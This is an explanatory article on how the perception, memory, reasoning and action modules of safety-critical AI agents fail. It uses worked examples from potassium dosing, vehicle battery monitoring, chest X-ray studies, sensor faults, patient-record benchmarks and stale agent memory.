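# Reliability of perception, memory, reasoning and action modules in safety-critical AI agents

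## The parts of an agentic system and what safety-critical means

An agentic system is software, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps. It takes in information about its surroundings, records it, chooses an action, carries it out, and observes the result before choosing again. In much of the work in hospitals and machine maintenance, someone similarly looks at a reading, compares it with a rule and with what happened last time, and places an order or changes a setting. If a wrong order or setting could injure a person, engineers call the system safety-critical and want evidence that it is reliable before anyone uses it.

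Researchers usually divide an agentic system into modules for perception, memory, reasoning and planning, and action. Each can fail in its own way, and a failure in one can pass into the next.

### A potassium order, step by step

Blood potassium has to stay within a narrow range, because too little or too much can disturb the heart's rhythm. Checking the level and ordering a replacement dose is routine hospital work. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes it among 300 tasks from two physicians, which test agents in a simulated patient-record system. The system holds the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients, with about 785,000 entries. It uses FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health records, in which a GET request reads from the record and a POST request writes to it.

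The clinician's instruction is to check this patient's most recent potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order replacement according to the dosing instructions. The hospital supplies the model with the current date and time (the model has no clock), the codes for the test and the drug, and the dosing rule, which is 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 mEq/L below the threshold, with a goal of 3.5. A milliequivalent (mEq) is a unit of amount for charged substances such as potassium. With the threshold at 3.5, a result of 3.1 is 0.4 below it, so the right order is 40 mEq.

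In a successful run, the model might first write a GET request for the patient's potassium results. A small controlling program, the orchestrator, sends the request to the record server and adds the raw reply to the conversation. In the second round the model must find the newest value in that reply, compare it with the threshold, work out the dose and write a POST request containing the order. The orchestrator reports success, and the model finishes in the third round. In each round the model can read, write or finish, and a run that needs more than eight rounds counts as a failure. *Medmarks* (2026), an open-source suite of medical benchmarks, includes a second version of MedAgentBench that keeps the potassium dosing task and the eight-round limit.

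The loop in this test is incomplete. To avoid restarting the server for every task, Jiang and colleagues let GET requests through but held back POST requests. The orchestrator checks only that an order is readable as structured data, then returns a success message to the model. Grading rules examine the order's contents afterwards. The agent therefore never sees its own order in the chart or the patient's potassium level the next morning. On a real ward, those later observations might reveal a mistake.

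### An overheating vehicle

A second example, with more parts, is the hypothetical agent in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), which monitors the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous service vehicles. It sorts through anomalies, recommends responses and, within narrow limits, carries out actions that people have approved in advance.

When a vehicle sends an over-temperature alert, a goal manager turns it into a diagnosis task. The planner, often a generative model, drafts a hypothesis that recent fast charging and hot weather may have made the battery cells drift out of balance faster. It proposes fetching more detailed temperature maps and running a simulation on a digital twin (a computer model of that vehicle). If the predicted risk is too high, it also proposes derating the vehicle, meaning running it at reduced power, while the operator plans a service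 stop. A verifier compares the hypothesis with known failure modes and the proposed steps with policy. An execution gateway then checks the parameters and runs the simulation. A supervisor component must wait for these steps to finish before it can authorise the derating, which is reversible, and raise a priority ticket. If a check fails, because data are missing or the evidence conflicts, the system changes nothing on the vehicle and hands the case to a human.

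Nowaczyk offers this as an illustration of how someone could build such a system, but it provides no evidence of how well one would work.

### Six functions, and a condition that nobody sees

For medical agents there is a formal definition. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey from July 2026, write an agent as a set of six functional modules:

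A = (P, R, L, M, T, F)

P is perception, R reasoning, L planning, M memory, T tool use and F action reflection. Perception turns raw signals into a form that the reasoning step can use. Reasoning draws clinical conclusions from them, and planning puts the next actions in order. Memory holds both the current case and experience from earlier ones. Tool use is the point at which the agent reaches outside itself, to a database or a calculator. Action reflection evaluates each step after the agent has taken it and feeds the verdict back. The two examples fit the scheme roughly like this:

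| Function | Potassium agent | Vehicle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds the newest potassium value in the server's reply | Draws on alerts, temperature maps and maintenance logs |
| Reasoning | Compares the value with the threshold and works out the dose | Forms a hypothesis about the cause of the heat |
| Planning | Reads first, orders second | Temperature maps, then simulation, then perhaps derating |
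| Memory | The conversation so far | Notes on the current case, plus a store of past cases |
| Tool use | GET and POST requests | Telemetry queries, simulation, derating command |
| Action reflection | Takes in the reply and either continues or finishes | Uses the simulated risk to settle whether to derate |

Zhu, Tian and colleagues build an important assumption into their definition, which is that the agent cannot directly observe the patient's condition (partial observability). It has only images, earlier reports and tool outputs, which are indirect and incomplete, so it must estimate the true state and keep revising that estimate. In their account, perception and memory build and retain the estimate (called a belief), reasoning and planning turn it into actions, tool use carries out the actions, and reflection uses the results to correct the estimate.

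In the potassium case, the reading can differ widely from the patient's current level. The figure of 3.1 comes from blood drawn some hours ago, and the patient may have received a dose or lost more potassium since then. Red cells that burst in the tube also leak potassium and raise the reading, so a patient with a low level can appear normal. An agent could therefore follow the dosing rule perfectly and still order the wrong amount for the patient. The vehicle agent has a similar problem because it receives temperatures only from where the sensors are and has to infer the state of the battery cells.

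This limits what a test can show. MedAgentBench grades orders against the chart and the dosing instructions, so a perfect score would mean that the model handled the chart perfectly. It would not show whether the chart matched the patient, which the model could not establish through better arithmetic.

### Modules are roles

The six boxes in a diagram of an agent are often a single piece of software. Zhu, Tian and colleagues describe a single model with a set of tools as the simplest design for medical agents and still the dominant one. The potassium agent has this design. The same model picks out the value, does the subtraction and writes the order. Its memory is the text of the conversation, and no boundary inside the model separates perceiving from reasoning.

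That makes it harder to tell which part failed. Suppose the agent orders 20 mEq where 40 was right. It would place the same order whether it misread 3.1 as 3.3 and calculated correctly, or read 3.1 correctly and miscalculated. An investigator can tell these errors apart only if the trajectory, the full chronological record of the run, shows which value the model read, and even then has to trust that the model used that value. This is easier with Nowaczyk's vehicle agent, because its roles are separate components and the messages between them are logged.

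Authors also differ on what counts as part of an agent. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a basic agent three modules (perception, reasoning and action) and reserves the term "agentic system" for several agents that work together with shared memory and a coordinating layer. Most other writers use the term for a single agent too. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) treats memory as useful but not essential to every implementation, and human oversight as a safeguard around the agent rather than one of its capabilities. So a pharmacist who reviews the potassium order makes the ward safer without making the agent more reliable.

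### How agents differ from chatbots and from control software

A single-answer model takes an input, produces an output and stops. *From assistance to autonomy* (Chen, Qin and Chen, 2026), a review of AI in cardiology, distinguishes predictive models, generative models and agents. Predictive models estimate an outcome, such as readmission for heart failure. Generative models produce text or images. Agents perceive, decide and act in pursuit of a goal. Jiang and colleagues use pneumonia to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot can describe the usual hospital treatment. An agent asked to prepare a treatment plan would calculate the patient's risk scores, check for allergies and drug interactions, retrieve earlier culture results and queue the antibiotics for a physician to sign.

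An agent may enter a mistake in a patient's chart before anyone reviews it, and then build on that mistake in its next step, whereas a reader has a chance to catch a chatbot's mistake before it affects a patient. For this reason, Zhu, Tian and colleagues treat correctness in the more demanding clinical settings as a property of the whole trajectory rather than of any single output.

Conventional control software also acts, and has for decades. Nowaczyk describes reactive and deliberative designs. Reactive designs map each observation to an action through fixed rules or learned policies; they are fast but do badly when a task needs foresight. Deliberative designs search for a plan using an explicit model of the world; they can be slow, and they fail when that model is wrong. Engineers value repeatability in such software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI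 Agent Reliability*, point out that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, whereas agents that contain a language model have built-in randomness, so the same task can unfold differently on a second run.

One line of ordinary code could apply the potassium dosing rule, and for a result of 3.1 it would return 40 every time. The advantage of an agent is that the same model takes instructions in plain English and also handles referrals, blood pressure entries and overdue laboratory tests, without anyone writing a separate program for each. A designer can also combine the two approaches. Nowaczyk considers such hybrids the most practical template, with fast, simple rules close to the machinery and slower reasoning in a supervising role.

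### The terms

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. Its examples include medical devices and aircraft flight control. *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, also applies the term to single functions and components, which suits agents better. For example, looking up a patient's record number is a minor task in itself, but it becomes safety-critical when the next step orders a drug for whoever has that number.

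*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute NIST is now revising, adopts the standard engineering definition of reliability. A reliable item does what its users require, without failing, for a set time and under set conditions. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. Suppose two agents are equally accurate, each getting 90 potassium orders out of 100 right. The first fails whenever the laboratory reports its values in an unusual format, while the second fails on a different ten orders each time. The hospital can send the unusual formats to a pharmacist, but it has no such remedy for the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy, by how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is and how much harm its failures do.

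A reliable system is not necessarily safe. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. An agent that applies an incorrect dosing table without error is reliable in a narrow sense but still dangerous.

The terms for seeing inside a system are less settled. NIST ties transparency to what happened in the system, explainability to how it reached a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the decision means for the user. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues use interpretability for a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision, and explainability for the techniques that help a person do so; they add that many people treat the words as synonyms. Opacity is the opposite condition, in which people cannot find out what a module received, did or passed on, or why. It can arise because a hospital did not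 keep the agent's requests and replies, which it can fix by keeping them. It can also arise when the hospital has every message on file but still cannot say why the model wrote 40, a problem with no comparably simple fix.

### A claim to test

In a January 2026 preprint, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue that in safety-critical settings, if any process by which agents perceive, reason, communicate or act is opaque, whether "within or between agents", the reliability and safety of the whole system can be compromised. They support this claim with argument and earlier literature, and report no experiment of their own.

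Opacity almost certainly does damage sometimes, but the claim that it can do so in any module, however good the checks around it, is much stronger. Opacity doesn't directly change a dose. An unexplained order for 40 mEq is the same as an explained one, and if 40 is right, the patient comes to no harm. Opacity has to do its damage indirectly, either because staff miss a fault or because they notice it but can't find its source, and it happens again. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues describe a perception error that affects the reasoning two steps later, then the choice of tool, and shows up as a failed action only at the seventh step.

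Nowaczyk argues that reliability depends mainly on architecture, and that permissions, validators and simulations can limit what a planner does even when nobody can follow its reasoning. His design still logs every step, so only the inside of the model may remain opaque. NIST says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is.

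An experiment could help decide between these positions. Researchers would plant a known error in one module, such as a wrong potassium value, and compare how often reviewers catch it when they can see that module's workings and when they can't. If the checks outside the module caught the error equally often either way, that would suggest the word "any" is too strong.

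## Perception of images, sensor readings and patient records

Perception can go wrong before any software is involved, as when burst blood cells make a low potassium level look normal. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent receives with an observation function, Z(o | s, a), the probability of receiving observation o when the true state is s and the agent has just taken action a. When two states can produce the same observation, the agent cannot tell them apart by reasoning from that observation alone.

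Agents usually lose more information after that, because software compresses the observation into text or a few numbers that a language model can process. The information lost depends on the kind of input.

### Medical images

A digital chest X-ray is a grid of grey values, often more than 2,000 pixels on a side. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, shrinks the grid, and an encoder turns it into a short series of vectors called tokens. The language part of the model then processes these much as it processes words. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) ran MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, at its default setting of 896 by 896 pixels and 256 tokens. Each token therefore represents about 3,100 pixels, and a detail as fine as a hairline fracture may be lost. The model also receives only the views someone sends it, and some findings are visible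 only from the side or in comparison with an earlier image.

In a simple agent, the model that interprets the input also answers the question or chooses the next step. The larger radiology systems reviewed in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divide the work among modules. One analyses the image, another drafts the report and another may check it. A module that receives only the words "no fluid around the lungs" cannot determine from them how clear the image was or how close the image module came to reporting fluid.

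### Tests of whether models use the image

A model can often name the right diagnosis without the image, because the patient's history and the answer options already narrow it down. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tests for this by counting a model as visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is missing or uninformative.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions, so many of the latter hardly needed an image. On 175 *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with it and 37.7% without it, while guessing among five options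 would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions without the images because it frequently refused to answer, which would be the better behaviour on a ward.

Much of GPT-5's advantage over guessing when it couldn't see the image came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. Its score with the image rose to 90.9% because the wrong options were now easy to rule out.

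Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle, memorised links between pictures and answers. That interpretation seems a little harsh. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored about 17% at most, so the new images must have changed many of GPT-5's answers. The new images may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge.

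Models differ considerably in how much accuracy they lose without the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a test on 60 Italian medical exam questions in which a blank placeholder replaced each image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25% in that test, while the accuracy of three other models fell by less than 10%.

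For an agent, an image that goes missing by accident is more worrying. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described details of the absent image more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It named diseases far more often than normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. If an upload fails, the next module may therefore receive a confident description of a tumour instead of an error message.

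Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without images. They also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading models and the radiologists on new questions from that benchmark. These results are strong evidence that the benchmarks contain textual clues, but weaker evidence about what the leading models do when they have the image, because a model that can guess the answer from the text may still use the image.

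Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether AI systems read findings from chest X-rays when answering questions about them. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced each X-ray with one from a patient with the same status for that finding, and separately with one from a patient with the opposite status. The correct answer changed only in the second swap, so a system that reads the finding should keep its correct answers after the first swap and change them after the second.

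| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

The first three systems use the image, but when the finding changes so that a previously correct answer becomes wrong, they still give that answer about half the time. LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, so they did not depend on the finding. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

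The researchers also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three systems that use the image. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on that region than when it did not, so a hospital could not use the confidence score to tell which answers came from the image.

A working agent usually also has the patient's chart, which may contain an earlier report on the same condition. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues asked MedGemma-27B 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then swapped the image for another, nearly always of the same patient. The swap changed 20.9% of the answers when the prompt left out the written report and 4.3% when it included the report.

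Following the report is sensible if the report is right, and in about four-fifths of these trials the swap did not change the recorded answer. But in the trials where the recorded answer did change, the model, with the report present, changed its own answer no more often than in the others. In a smaller version of the test, a warning that the report might be wrong made no clear difference. The image noticeably shifted the model's preference between yes and no in about a third of trials, but seldom far enough to change the answer. The recorded answers came from reports, which limits how well the study can test whether the model perceived the images correctly. *PSF-Med* (2026) similarly found that this model gave the same answer in 84 to 89% of cases when the image carried no information.

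An agent that reads a new X-ray alongside an old report may largely repeat the old report. If the patient's pneumonia has cleared up or begun since then, the agent could miss the change while appearing to have checked the new X-ray.

Swapping images requires no access to the inside of a model, so a hospital could use it to test a system that it cannot otherwise inspect. It is also a more direct test than a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a model attended to. People can therefore find a serious perception fault without seeing inside the module, which counts against the strongest version of the claim about opacity. However, they have to know to look for the fault, and a swap doesn't show why the model ignored the image.

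### Continuous signals

A bedside monitor or a robot controller sends a stream of numbers, each with a time and a channel. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine understanding, draws on recordings with over 100 channels from two robot arms, one of which reports 125 times a second. At that rate, one minute contains at least 750,000 numbers, so someone has to decide how to reduce them.

*PhysioBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents heart, pulse, brain and sleep recordings in three formats. Ordinary language models receive the signal as text, vision-language models receive a plot of the waveform, and specialised time-series models receive the numbers through their own encoder. Other designs summarise the data before giving it to the model. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) converts industrial signals into sentences about trend, periodicity and deviation from normal, and lets the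 model request further signals if it needs them. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reduces each stretch of vehicle data to a snapshot of engine speed, temperature, throttle position, fuel-rail pressure and torque, plus flags for conditions such as over-temperature. Its developers first tried a single row of readings, but this was unreliable because one row cannot show a jump or an instability, so they settled on windows of twenty time steps.

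Summarizing readings seems to help language models diagnose faults. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne et al., 2025) compared raw readings with descriptive statistics and found that the models did best with the statistics. But a summary can remove the information a diagnosis depends on. Suppose one patient's heart rate climbs steadily from 60 to 120 over ten minutes and another's falls from 120 to 60 at the same pace. Both have the same average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, yet one patient may be getting worse while the other recovers. A designer can add the trend to the summary, but only after thinking of it. The same is true of a brief pause in the heartbeat or a vibration that appears under load.

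Even with suitable input, language models interpret such signals rather poorly. PhysioBench contains 61.4 million multiple-choice questions with known answers, drawn from 22 public datasets. Li and colleagues tested 21 models on a sample of 40,000 questions, split evenly among the four types of recording, and found none that did well across signals and tasks. Performance also depended on the wording of the question. If an agent writes its own questions to a signal-reading model, it could get different descriptions of the same heartbeat from two wordings of the same request.

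*FactoryBench* tests reading a signal separately from reasoning about it. Its 69,691 questions cover four levels: what the machine is doing now, how an event such as a collision will affect the signals, what would have happened if a fault had occurred earlier, and what an operator should do. The developers introduced 27 types of fault into their own recordings, so they know the right answers. They tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and corrected the scores for guessing, so zero means no better than chance. No model passed 50% on the first three levels. The best model on those levels came fourth on the last, which suggests that describing a machine's state well doesn't guarantee good advice about it.

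These models have a fair amount of general knowledge about machines. In *FailureSensorIQ* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures, the best closed models approached expert level, but scores dropped considerably when the developers altered the questions or added distractions. Newer models may do better on all of these tests. In the meantime, a designer can give the agent a conventional detector, built for one kind of signal, as a tool. The language model then receives the detector's output instead of the waveform, so it inherits the detector's false alarms.

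### Sensor faults and the standard defences

All of these tests assume that the sensor is working. In practice a sensor can fail in ways that still produce normal-looking numbers.

| Fault | Example | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | A battery sensor reports exactly 31.0 °C for an hour of fast charging | Working sensors fluctuate slightly, so a perfectly flat line is suspicious |
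| Drift | A pressure sensor reads a little higher every week | Comparison with a second sensor or a calibrated reference |
| Dropout | An electrode comes loose and readings stop | The age of the newest reading |
| Wrong unit | A body temperature of 99 °F arrives labelled as 99 °C | A limit on possible values |
| Wrong timestamp | A monitor's clock runs an hour slow, so a reading from after a dose appears to come from before it | Comparison with a reference clock |

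The conversion to text can hide these faults. Some software fills a gap by repeating the last value, which turns a dropout into a stuck value. Other software averages only the readings it has, so an average of ten readings looks the same as an average of six hundred. An agent that receives only "mean temperature 31 °C" cannot detect either problem. The text should therefore include the number of readings, the age of the newest one and the unit.

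Engineers' oldest defence is to install more than one sensor. Two sensors that disagree reveal that something is wrong, but not which of them to believe. With three, a simple voter can take the middle value. If three battery sensors read 41, 42 and 67 °C, the voter passes on 42 and flags the third. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong at once is

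3p²(1 − p) + p³, with p = 0.01, or about 0.0003.

That is 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the risk with one sensor.

The benefit of voting among three sensors depends mostly on their failing independently. If a shared power supply or a mistake in unit conversion corrupts all three readings one time in a thousand, that is more than three times as likely as two separate failures, and the voter will pass on the wrong value without flagging it. Similarly, if one language model is asked three times about the same plot, the answers share the same training and input, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three thermometers. Some redundancy is still far better than none, and aircraft have crashed after software acted on a single faulty sensor.

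Simple plausibility limits let a program reject a blood oxygen saturation above 100%, or a battery pack temperature that appears to rise by 20 degrees in a second. The program can also compare related signals, such as the heart rate from the chest electrodes and the pulse from the finger clip. *FactoryBench* allows a more refined check by recording what the controller commanded, the conditions at the time and how the machine responded. In a healthy machine, the command and conditions predict the response, so a fault shows up as a gap between the predicted and measured response. A faulty sensor can produce the same gap, so an agent needs to investigate before deciding what to repair.

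Limits on accepted sensor readings do little to catch drift, because a drifting sensor's readings can stay within the normal range for months. A more serious problem is that tight limits can reject readings from real emergencies. For example, software might silently discard a heart rate of 210 as impossible when the reading is correct. It is safer to pass the value on with a flag.

The third defence is to detect inputs unlike the model's training data. Qi and colleagues place this check in the perception stage, together with an estimate of uncertainty. A common method measures how far a new input lies from the training examples in the encoder's internal representation, and sends anything beyond a threshold to a person. Some models sometimes reject unsuitable images unprompted. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599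 of 1,852 questions, usually because there was no chest in the picture. It declined only 840 times when the replacement was random noise. When Gemma or the other two vision-language systems that use the image did answer about the cat or the noise, they always answered that the finding was absent. A corrupted file could therefore produce a normal result, whereas Asadi and colleagues' open-ended questions about missing images tended to produce answers that reported disease. An agent's designer can't assume that a model given a failed input will err on the safe side.

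A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag an X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name, because the image itself is not unusual. Catching this error requires checking the patient's identity. Accuracy can also decline gradually, for instance over several months after a hospital replaces its scanners. Yi and colleagues describe ReclAIm, a system of agents that monitors image classifiers for such decline. It detected that 8 of 18 classifiers had deteriorated, in one case by 40.6%, and retraining brought them back to within 2% of their original performance. This monitoring needs a steady supply of cases with known answers, which many hospitals would have to pay someone to produce.

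### Patient records

To read a patient record, the agent must query the server, which returns a list of structured entries, each with a code, a date, a status and usually a value. An empty list can mean that something never happened, that nobody recorded it, or that the query was wrong.

An entry's meaning depends on its type and status. In FHIR, the format that the potassium agent uses, a medication request is an order and doesn't show that the patient received the drug. A laboratory result with the status "entered-in-error" is invalid. If the 3.1 in the potassium example had that status, an agent that read only the number would order 40 mEq based on an invalid result.

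In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to separate failures to find a record from failures to interpret it. They started with 225 synthetic patients and questions such as whether a patient received a certain vaccine at the most recent completed visit. For each question they made four versions of the chart, keeping the patient and the question the same. The first lists the vaccination as completed, which supports the claim that the patient received it. The second lists it as "not-done", which refutes the claim. The third has no relevant entry, so the evidence is insufficient, and the fourth has both a completed and a "not-done" entry, so the evidence is conflicting. To score a strict success, an agent has to give the right label, cite exactly the records that justify it and, if the answer depends on something being absent, show that it searched completely.

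In their main experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues tested whether explaining one term improved GPT-5.6 Luna's performance. People call a visit "completed", but its status in FHIR is "finished", and "completed" is not a valid status for a visit. The researchers ran the model on 3,600 matched pairs of tasks, once with the ordinary wording and once with a note explaining this. The note raised strict success from 40.7% to 51.3%, a gain of 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 12.8).

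In the 900 pairs where the right label was "insufficient evidence", the same note reduced the share of correct labels from 49.2% to 29.3%. Judging from the agent's search logs, this was probably because the note led it to visits that it often misinterpreted. Without the note, the agent found the visit in 661 of the 900 cases. In many of the others it found nothing and so correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient. With the note, it found the visit every time. Of the 226 labels that went from right to wrong, 170 were in cases where the agent found the visit only with the note. In the 661 cases where it found the visit both times, the share of correct labels hardly changed.

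The failed search had been hiding the poor interpretation. Cuturrufo and colleagues caution that their log analysis shows an association and doesn't prove the cause, but a second study with 48 new patients and two models also found better overall scores and worse labels for missing evidence. In smaller tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed no clear gain from the note, so its effect depends on the model.

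Some of the interpretation errors may come from not knowing the benchmark's rules. In a further test on edited charts from 74 real, de-identified patients, Luna labelled missing evidence correctly in 1 of 148 cases. When given the complete rules for what each status means, it labelled all 148 correctly. Partial instructions could increase errors. When Luna was given a note that explained which laboratory results count as usable but left out other conditions, its unsupported positive labels rose from 3 to 15 in 32 cases with missing evidence. One clinical reviewer agreed with the benchmark's labels in 22 of 24 selected cases and another agreed in all 24, which gives some support for the rules, though the sample is small.

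A hospital that graded only the final labels would have counted many of the agent's failed searches as successes. The researchers did not need to see inside the model to find the fault, but they did need a log of every query and reply between the model and the server.

### Acting on alarms

An agent's input is often an alarm from another system that has already interpreted the signal. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of deteriorations and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal periods. Most of its alarms will still be false if deteriorations are rare enough.

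Take 10,000 monitoring periods, of which 1%, or 100, contain a deterioration. The monitor catches 90 of them and misses 10. Of the 9,900 normal periods, 5% bring a false alarm, which makes 495. There are 585 alarms in all, and 90 of them are real:

P(deterioration | alarm) = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the alarms are correct. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 periods without one contain a deterioration.

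Yi and colleagues report a similar problem in software that looks for errors in radiology reports, about 3 to 5% of which contain one. One system that checked its own findings in several passes raised the share of correct warnings from 6.3% to 15.9%, but more than four in five warnings were still false.

An agent that records an alarm as "the patient is deteriorating" has made a perception error, because the alarm has only raised the probability of deterioration from 1% to 15%. The agent should pass on that 15% estimate. Staff on a busy ward learn to discount a monitor that is usually wrong, though sometimes they discount it too much, but an agent with a rule to treat the patient after every alarm would do so after all 495 false alarms.

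If there is a 15% chance that a case is real, an agent that acts on it does more good than harm on average when the benefit in a real case is more than 5.5 times the harm in a false one. Asking a nurse to look at the patient, or running a vehicle at reduced power for ten minutes, may well meet that condition, but giving a drug with serious side effects may not.

The agent can also look for confirmation first. If a second, independent test had the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms would be right. However, the two tests together would miss 19 out of 100 deteriorations instead of 10. The improvement also disappears if the second test repeats the first one's mistake. A loose electrode that set off one alarm will probably set off the next, so the confirmation should come from a different sensor or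 from someone at the bedside.

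## Memory and the use of past information

An agent that reads a value correctly still has to store it, find it again and check whether it is still current. The potassium agent hardly faces this problem, because its only memory is the conversation, which starts empty for every task. The revised agent in the second version of MedAgentBench does have a memory. An agent that follows a patient for months needs to remember more than one conversation. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent for patients on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. One blood test shows whether today's level is on target, but an agent with access to earlier tests could also notice that the level keeps dropping too low, which may mean that the patient is missing doses.

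### Working context and long-term store

The working context is all the text that the model receives during the current case, including the instruction, the replies from other systems and its own notes. It has a maximum length, and it disappears when the case ends. The long-term store is a database outside the model that the agent can search in later cases. Nowaczyk divides it into episodic memory, a log of earlier cases with their actions and outcomes, and semantic memory, which holds documents and facts. The vehicle agent would keep the repair that fixed last summer's overheating in episodic memory and the battery manual in semantic memory.

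A stored entry can affect a decision only if software copies it into the working context. The agent writes the entry, and software indexes it, often by converting it into a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, a search program converts it in the same way and returns the closest entries, perhaps five or twenty. As the store grows, the agent condenses old entries into summaries and deletes some. According to *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of healthcare agents, an agent may use either fixed or learned rules to decide what to save and when to look it up.

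### Yesterday's potassium

Suppose blood drawn on Monday morning shows a potassium level of 3.1, below the threshold of 3.5. The agent orders 40 mEq of potassium and the patient takes it. At six on Tuesday morning, the agent writes a summary for the day shift, "potassium 3.1, below threshold", and the memory store stamps it with the time of writing instead of the time of the blood draw. Blood drawn at seven shows 3.7. At nine, a clinician asks the agent to check the latest potassium and replace it if necessary. The agent searches its memory, finds an entry with Tuesday's date and doesn't query the server.

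Given that premise, every later step is correct. The order for 40 mEq follows the dosing rule and has the right patient and drug in a valid format, but the agent should have ordered nothing. The extra dose might do little harm to a patient with healthy kidneys, but it could be dangerous to one whose kidneys clear potassium poorly. If the level had been 3.7 on Monday and 3.1 on Tuesday, the agent would have ordered nothing when the patient needed 40 mEq, and a pharmacist would have had no order to question.

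*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same error with real patient data. It asked the systems it tested for a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8, an earlier value from the same hospital stay. For a patient on the blood thinner heparin, the older value could suggest lowering the dose, while the newer one could suggest raising it.

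An error saved to memory carries over into later runs, whereas a misreading often ends with the run because the next run reads the chart again. After Tuesday's order, the agent may save "potassium 3.1 on Tuesday, 40 mEq given". On Wednesday, two entries then show a low level, and the replacement seems not to be working. If the laboratory later marks Monday's result as entered in error, the correction reaches the chart but may not reach the agent's saved copies.

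Saving a value also changes how errors cluster. Suppose an agent uses a patient's weight to set a daily drug dose, and misreads the weight 1% of the time. If it reads the chart every morning for ten days, the chance of at least one wrong dose is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and most of the patients affected get only one. If it reads the weight once and saves it, the chance falls to 1%, but a misreading makes all ten doses wrong. The expected number of wrong doses per patient is 0.1 either way. Ten wrong doses in a row for one patient are probably worse than one each for ten patients, and running the agent again won't reveal the error, because it will use the same saved weight.

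### Saving and replacing entries

An agent can save something that was never true. If the vehicle agent adds to its long-term store a guess by its planner that the battery cells have drifted out of balance, it may treat that guess as a diagnosis in a later case. Nowaczyk therefore recommends keeping scratch notes out of the long-term store unless they are backed by evidence and pass a check.

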